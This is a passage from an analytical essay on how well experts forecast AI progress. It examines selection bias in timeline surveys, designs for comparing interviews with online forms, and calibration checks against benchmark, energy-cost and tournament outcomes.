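Toby Walsh's survey shows an even larger difference between groups. Two groups of experts in AI and robotics gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for high-level machine intelligence. Readers of an online article about an AI system that had beaten professional poker players gave a median of 2039. The readers were mostly non-experts, so their earlier dates could reflect less knowledge, more interest in AI, or both. The 548 readers outnumbered the 301 experts, so pooling all the answers without weighting would have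 given the readers the most influence.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey suggests that interest in human-level AI affects the dates experts give more than it affects their willingness to answer. Attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than attendees of two general conferences, but a slightly smaller share of those who received a link finished the survey (45 of 120, or 38%, compared with 119 of 286, or 42%). Recruiting at the specialist conference probably did more to bring in early dates than any eagerness to respond among its attendees. People who expect human-level AI soon have a good reason to join that field, so experts on artificial general intelligence are a selected group before anyone surveys them.

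These comparisons don't settle the argument about overconfidence, because they concern dates and not the width of each person's range. A survey team could examine width by comparing people who answered immediately with those who needed several reminders. The late respondents came close to not answering, so if their ranges were narrower than the early respondents', non-respondents' ranges might be narrower still.

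### Why more respondents do not solve this

A larger sample reduces random error but leaves selection bias untouched. If experts' median forecasts have a standard deviation of σ years and the willing experts differ from the whole group by b years on average, then for n respondents

typical error = √(b² + σ²/n)

Here, error means the distance from the average opinion of all the experts, not from the true arrival date. The next table uses invented values of 15 years for σ and 4 years for b.

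| Respondents | Typical error with selection bias | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 100 | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 2,000 | 4.0 years | 0.3 years |

Going from 20 respondents to 2,000 reduces the typical error by only 1.2 years. A random sample of 14 experts would do as well as the 2,000 volunteers. A survey's budget might therefore be better spent on persuading a small random sample to answer than on emailing thousands more people.

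Without any assumptions about the non-respondents, the uncertainty is much greater. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 15% of experts respond and give human-level AI an average chance of 50% by some year. The average for the full group would be 7.5% (0.15 × 50%) if all the others would have said 0%, and 92.5% (7.5% + 85%) if they would all have said 100%. It could be anywhere in that range, no matter how many people the 15% represents.

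This range is too wide for most purposes because it allows for every non-respondent being certain, which nobody believes. If we assume that the non-respondents' average lies between 30% and 70%, the full group's average must lie between 33% and 67%. Median dates have no worst-case limit when fewer than half the experts respond, because the others could put the group's median anywhere.

Data from AI Impacts' pilot could replace some of these assumptions. Before the main survey, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. They report that the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, which led them to pay everyone. Comparing the two groups' forecasts could show whether people who are reluctant to respond forecast differently. If, say, 10% responded without payment and expected to wait 30 years on average,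 while 20% responded with payment and expected 28, the people whom the money persuaded would have expected 26 on average. We would still learn little about researchers whom $50 could not persuade.

### Separating willingness from the interview

Baker and colleagues called for a study of real experts that avoids sample bias. Researchers could separate the effect of willingness from that of the interview by first asking each expert whether she would accept either an interview or an online form, or only the form. They would then randomly assign the experts willing to do either, and give the form to those who would only answer online.

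The difference between the two randomly assigned groups shows the effect of the interview. The difference between willing experts who get the form and experts who would accept only the form shows the effect of selection, because both groups use the form. The table gives invented average uncertainty ranges for three possible results.

| Cause of the gap | Willing, interviewed | Willing, online | Online only |
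|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewing alone | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Selection alone | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

A study that compared only the interviewed experts with the online-only experts would find that the interviewed experts gave ranges 33% wider in all three cases. Researchers can tell the cases apart if they also include the middle group. In the last row, interviewing widens the ranges by 20% and selection widens them by a further 11%.

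Experts need to agree to take part before they learn whether they will be interviewed or use the online tool, and the team should pay both groups the same. It should also ask everyone a few short forecasting questions beforehand, on a different subject so that the answers don't become anchors. If someone drops out, the team can check whether her ranges on those questions were unusual. It should report how many people left each group and repeat the calculation under different assumptions about how those people would have answered.

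If widths typically differ from the average by a factor of two, as assumed earlier, detecting a 20% effect of interviewing would take about 230 experts in each randomly assigned group. At the Amherst pace of 90 minutes per expert, interviewing one group would take about 345 hours. Detecting an 11% selection effect would take about 700 people in each online group.

A team without the resources for this could add one question to the end of an existing online survey, asking whether the respondent would agree to a two-hour interview. If the people who said yes had already given much wider ranges than those who said no, selection would be a more credible explanation. Some people who agree may not turn up, so the team should also invite a random sample of them and see who attends.

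Neither study would reach experts who refuse both modes. Researchers could ask them for a single date by email, or for their reason for refusing. An AI researcher who is too busy to take part may hold much the same views as her colleagues, but one whose employer forbids her to discuss unreleased systems may have information that nobody in the sample has.

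## Forecasts that can now be checked

Only outcomes can show whether experts' ranges were too narrow, and some outcomes are now known. Energy technologies mostly got cheaper faster than experts expected, and AI scores on standard tests exceeded many forecasts. In one online survey of AI forecasters, however, the share of outcomes that fell outside the forecasters' ranges was close to what it should have been. None of these records compares interviews with online forms.

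### A misplaced centre or a narrow range

An outcome can fall outside a range because the range was too narrow, or because the whole forecast was too high or too low. The surprise rate counts both kinds of error the same way. The table shows three invented forecasters who each give 80% ranges for many unrelated quantities, with errors that follow a bell curve.

| Forecaster | Outcomes below the range | Inside | Above |
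|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Right centre, ranges half as wide as they should be | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| Right width, centre too low by 1.3 standard deviations | 0% | 48% | 52% |

The last two forecasters have the same surprise rate, but the one whose ranges are too narrow misses on both sides, while the one whose centre is too low misses almost entirely because outcomes land above her range. Widening the ranges solves the first forecaster's problem. It would also catch more of the second's outcomes, but she would do better to find out why she keeps underestimating.

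### Energy costs against experts' forecasts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked earlier forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. They compared expert elicitations with two kinds of simple model, one based on the passage of time (Moore's law) and the other on how much of a technology the world had installed (Wright's law). Overall, the models captured the 2019 costs better than the experts did, and their medians were closer. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

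The experts therefore seem to have made both errors. When Meng and colleagues forecast the 2030 costs of ten technologies, the experts' ranges were also generally narrower than the models'. The researchers think a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces, probably caused the underestimates. Savage and colleagues report that retrospective reviews of other technology forecasts have found similar problems, with outcomes too often falling outside experts' ranges.

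Experts' central forecasts of wind power costs were too high. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues' *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs* reported the forecasts of 163 experts surveyed online in 2015. Wiser, Rand and Seel's *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reported a follow-up survey from 2020. The experts in the new survey expected costs to fall by 37–49% by 2050, which would make them 50% lower than the 2015 survey had predicted.

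On those figures, if wind power cost 100 in 2020, the new forecast for 2050 is 51 to 63 and the old one must have been roughly 102 to 126. Costs in 2020 were therefore already about as low as, or lower than, the 2015 experts had expected for 2050. To allow for this, an expert would have had to consider that 35 years of expected progress might happen in five.

Experts may also hesitate to say aloud forecasts that sound extreme. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, a commentator named Gambhir says that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in price over ten years, even though the price of solar power has fallen that much. An AI researcher who gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving next year may have the same fear, and might find it easier to type that into an anonymous form than to say it to an interviewer.

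Meng and colleagues' main results group all elicitations together, so they don't show whether interviewed energy experts forecast better than those surveyed online. The solar forecasts weakly suggest that they did. In the pooled studies, the interviewed experts gave much lower medians than the online ones, and given how far solar costs have fallen, their forecasts were probably closer to the truth. But the gap may be due to Harvard's questionnaire rather than the interview format. The wind surveys had no interviewed group to compare.

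### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts online from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Outcomes are now known for 38 of its 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores. The table lists the average probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
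|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, so at least part of the error was in their central estimates. The experts came closer on all four questions.

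In the same tournament, superforecasters and experts greatly overestimated progress in two other technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the true cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. Correcting all the forecasts for a tendency to underestimate technology would have improved the AI forecasts but made these worse.

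Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

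The short-term results give little help in choosing between AI timelines, because accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risks. A more relevant test is due in 2030, when the tournament will resolve a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Panel forecasts that events soon overtook

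The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has produced two quick tests of expert forecasts. In late 2025 it forecast AI's best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The question will therefore resolve to at least 33%, a score the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030.

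The size of the miss is less certain than it looks because the problem set was small. A reader pointed out in a comment that it had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. A rough 95% interval for its underlying success rate runs from 15% to 58%. The four best models before it had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The question is decided by the best score on any set, so a lucky result on a small set can settle it.

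The median forecast missed, but we can infer little from this about the width of individual ranges. Some panelists expected much faster progress, including the quarter of superforecasters who predicted at least 60% by 2030.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was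 within 20 minutes of the experts' median forecast.

The final answer may depend on a different set of tasks from the one behind the figure the panelists saw, so the two may not be comparable. METR's latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), came out in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

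The range in one individual forecast for the same year soon looked too narrow. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a January 2026 forecast of METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of about 15, 24 and 40 hours. Extending the long-run trend would have given a little under 20 hours, so the writer had already allowed for some acceleration. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the writer's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours. A lognormal curve fitted to the January percentiles gives a horizon that long a chance of only about 1%.

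However, the new guess is still a forecast, and the February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The writer also doubted that METR could create enough long tasks to measure the true value by December. Without those tasks, forecasters can't learn much about their calibration.

### Early milestones come in first

The AI Impacts surveys also cover many milestones narrower than high-level machine intelligence. The 2016 forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of translating languages by 2024 and of writing high-school essays by 2026. Language models were arguably writing good essays by 2023, about three years before the forecast date. But an event should happen before its median date half the time, so an early arrival alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

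Scoring only the milestones that AI has already reached can also make experts look too pessimistic about its progress. Suppose experts give each of ten milestones a 50% chance of being reached by 2030, and AI has reached three of them by 2026. An analyst who scores only those three will find that the experts were too pessimistic every time. The other seven may arrive in 2035 or later, but they can't be scored yet. A fair check compares the number reached by 2026 with the number the experts expected out of all ten. If they had given each milestone a 30% chance by then, the expected number would be three, which matches the result.

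Someone also has to decide when AI has reached a milestone. One teacher may give an essay a high grade when another would not, and two analysts can reach different scores from the same record if the milestone is vaguely defined. The panel's detailed resolution rules reduce this problem, as long as the test they refer to still exists.

### An online survey that was nearly calibrated

The best record of ranges comes from a survey about AI in 2025 by the AI Digest, a website on AI progress. It recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter, and gave them the option of adding 80% ranges to their forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the answers with the results:

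| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 127 | 85.8% |
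| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 132 | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 111 | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 111 | 73.0% |

About 702 of the 906 ranges (77%) contained the outcome. The other 23% missed it, compared with the 20% expected of 80% ranges. By contrast, the Amherst students' 90% ranges missed the outcome more than half the time. So people can give reasonable ranges about AI on a form, without an interviewer to challenge them.

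There are several reasons not to expect the same from a survey on AI timelines. The forecasts covered about one year, and the benchmarks had published scores to start from. Fewer than 40% of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may have been the more careful forecasters. The OSWorld result also changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after the analysis, so Epoch AI's 85.8% may be based on the older result.

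Two of the questions make the errors easier to tell apart. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was almost exactly right, but almost a quarter of the ranges missed the true value because many people's central estimates were far from the median and their ranges were too narrow to compensate. On revenue, the median forecast was about half the true value, and 42% of the ranges missed it.

Part of the revenue error came from the form, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included an August number for OpenAI. The actual total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure on the form. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, still far below the outcome.

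Some people predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, which was the theoretical maximum according to the survey's background information. An interviewer might have caught this mistake too, but setting up the form to reject such answers would have been much less work.

The respondents were not a typical group of AI researchers. Most had five years of experience in AI or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their success on benchmark questions does not show that these short timelines are right, because a person can predict next year's scores well and still misjudge how much they matter. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

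### Cases where AI arrived later than forecast

The survey's respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some reasoned that AI companies were working hard to improve their scores on it, others that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Their median forecast of 88% was higher than the share of problems solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run, which was 87%. Even so, 87.0% of their ranges contained the true score, because most were wide enough to include it even if their central estimate was off.

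*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, was further off on the same benchmark. It predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Epoch AI's analyst had expected FrontierMath scores clearly above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% was reasonable, but scores reached 40.7%. Planned Obsolescence reports that its forecasts for 2025 were also somewhat too high on benchmarks, but much too low on revenue. Its writer, whose 2026 forecast soon looked too cautious, had been too optimistic about the same kind of question a year earlier.

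AI progress on real work may be further behind forecasts than progress on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam is a commentator making a case, and task lengths for messy company work aren't directly comparable with those for METR's tasks. But Newsroom America reports a related weakness from METR's own update, in which staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful.

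High-level machine intelligence also covers tasks that nobody can score automatically. Forecasters who underestimated progress on coding tests could therefore still have predicted the arrival of high-level machine intelligence too early.

### Ranges that cannot all be right

In some cases, the ranges show overconfidence before the outcome is known. In late 2024, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of human contestants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. He asked for 90% ranges, but at most half of the ranges readers gave could be right, whatever the outcome (Carlini, 2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*). He saw the same overconfidence across all the questions.

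Ranges that don't overlap can't all contain the truth, as with the early and late answers to AI Impacts. If no outcome lies in more than half of the ranges, the surprise rate must be at least 50%. Any forecaster could have guaranteed that their range contained the outcome by answering 0% to 100%.

Carlini's test doesn't depend on whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, because if people's ranges don't overlap, no outcome can fall inside more than one of them. Some of the disagreement may come from people reading a question differently, for example in what counts as a well-known contest. A group can also pass the test and still be wildly overconfident, if everyone gives the same very narrow range.

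His readers were not a sample of experts, and he wrote in February 2025 that it was too early to grade them. He doesn't seem to have published any grades since. AI Impacts could now apply the same test to the respondents who gave 10% and 90% dates for high-level machine intelligence. It would only have to find the year that falls within the most ranges and check whether those ranges make up at least 80% of the total. Respondents who think it may never arrive would have to be handled separately.

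### Many questions, few independent tests

Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for the scores on 20 AI benchmarks every year. In nine years out of ten, progress is ordinary and all 20 scores fall inside her ranges. In the tenth, somebody discovers a much better training method and all 20 scores land above them. Over a century, 10% of the scores fall outside her ranges, which is the right rate for 90% ranges. But an analyst who looks at a single year will find that either none or all of them do, and will call her underconfident or very overconfident.

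Her 20 questions amount to one test per year. When misses are only partly linked, a standard formula gives the approximate number of independent tests:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here, n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between misses on different questions.

| Questions | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
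| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

If results on different questions have a correlation of 0.2, going from 20 questions to 100 adds the equivalent of less than one independent test. The 906 ranges in the AI Digest survey cover only seven outcomes, the same number as the Amherst students' forecasts. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general capability.

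In December 2024, during the survey, OpenAI announced o3 results that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. The median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Two surveys taken a few weeks apart would therefore have led to opposite conclusions about whether forecasters underestimate AI.

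The same caution applies to the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament. If they were independent, the superforecasters' average probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four happened (9.3% × 7.2% × 20.1% × 2.3%). If one burst of progress caused all of them, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The superforecasters still look too pessimistic about AI progress, but the evidence is far weaker than four independent errors would be.

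Energy forecasts have this problem too. A member of the Meng team warns in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, that their study covered one period and technologies whose costs were correlated. The same policies could have made several of them cheaper at once.

For the same reason, misses that all fall on one side don't prove that the experts' central estimates were wrong. The experts may have given a sensible probability to a fast year, which then happened. Distinguishing between these explanations requires forecasts from several periods, or questions whose outcomes have different causes. The AI Digest's questions on revenue and public concern were useful for this because one outcome was far above the median forecast and the other well below it.

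### No interview record to set beside them

The tournament, the panel, the AI Digest survey and Carlini's exercise all collected their forecasts online, so we have no scored AI forecasts from interviews to compare with them, although some may exist. The AI Digest survey shows that forecasters can give nearly calibrated ranges on one-year questions without an interview, but interviewed forecasters might have done better.

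Comparing interviews and online tools on the same AI questions would partly solve the problem of linked misses, because a surprising advance would affect both groups. But if interviews mainly get experts to imagine faster progress, as Nemet and colleagues inferred from energy costs, the interviewed group will do better in any year when AI progresses faster than expected and worse in any year when it progresses more slowly. If a trial ended in a single fast year, interviews could appear to reduce overconfidence when they had only moved the forecasts earlier.
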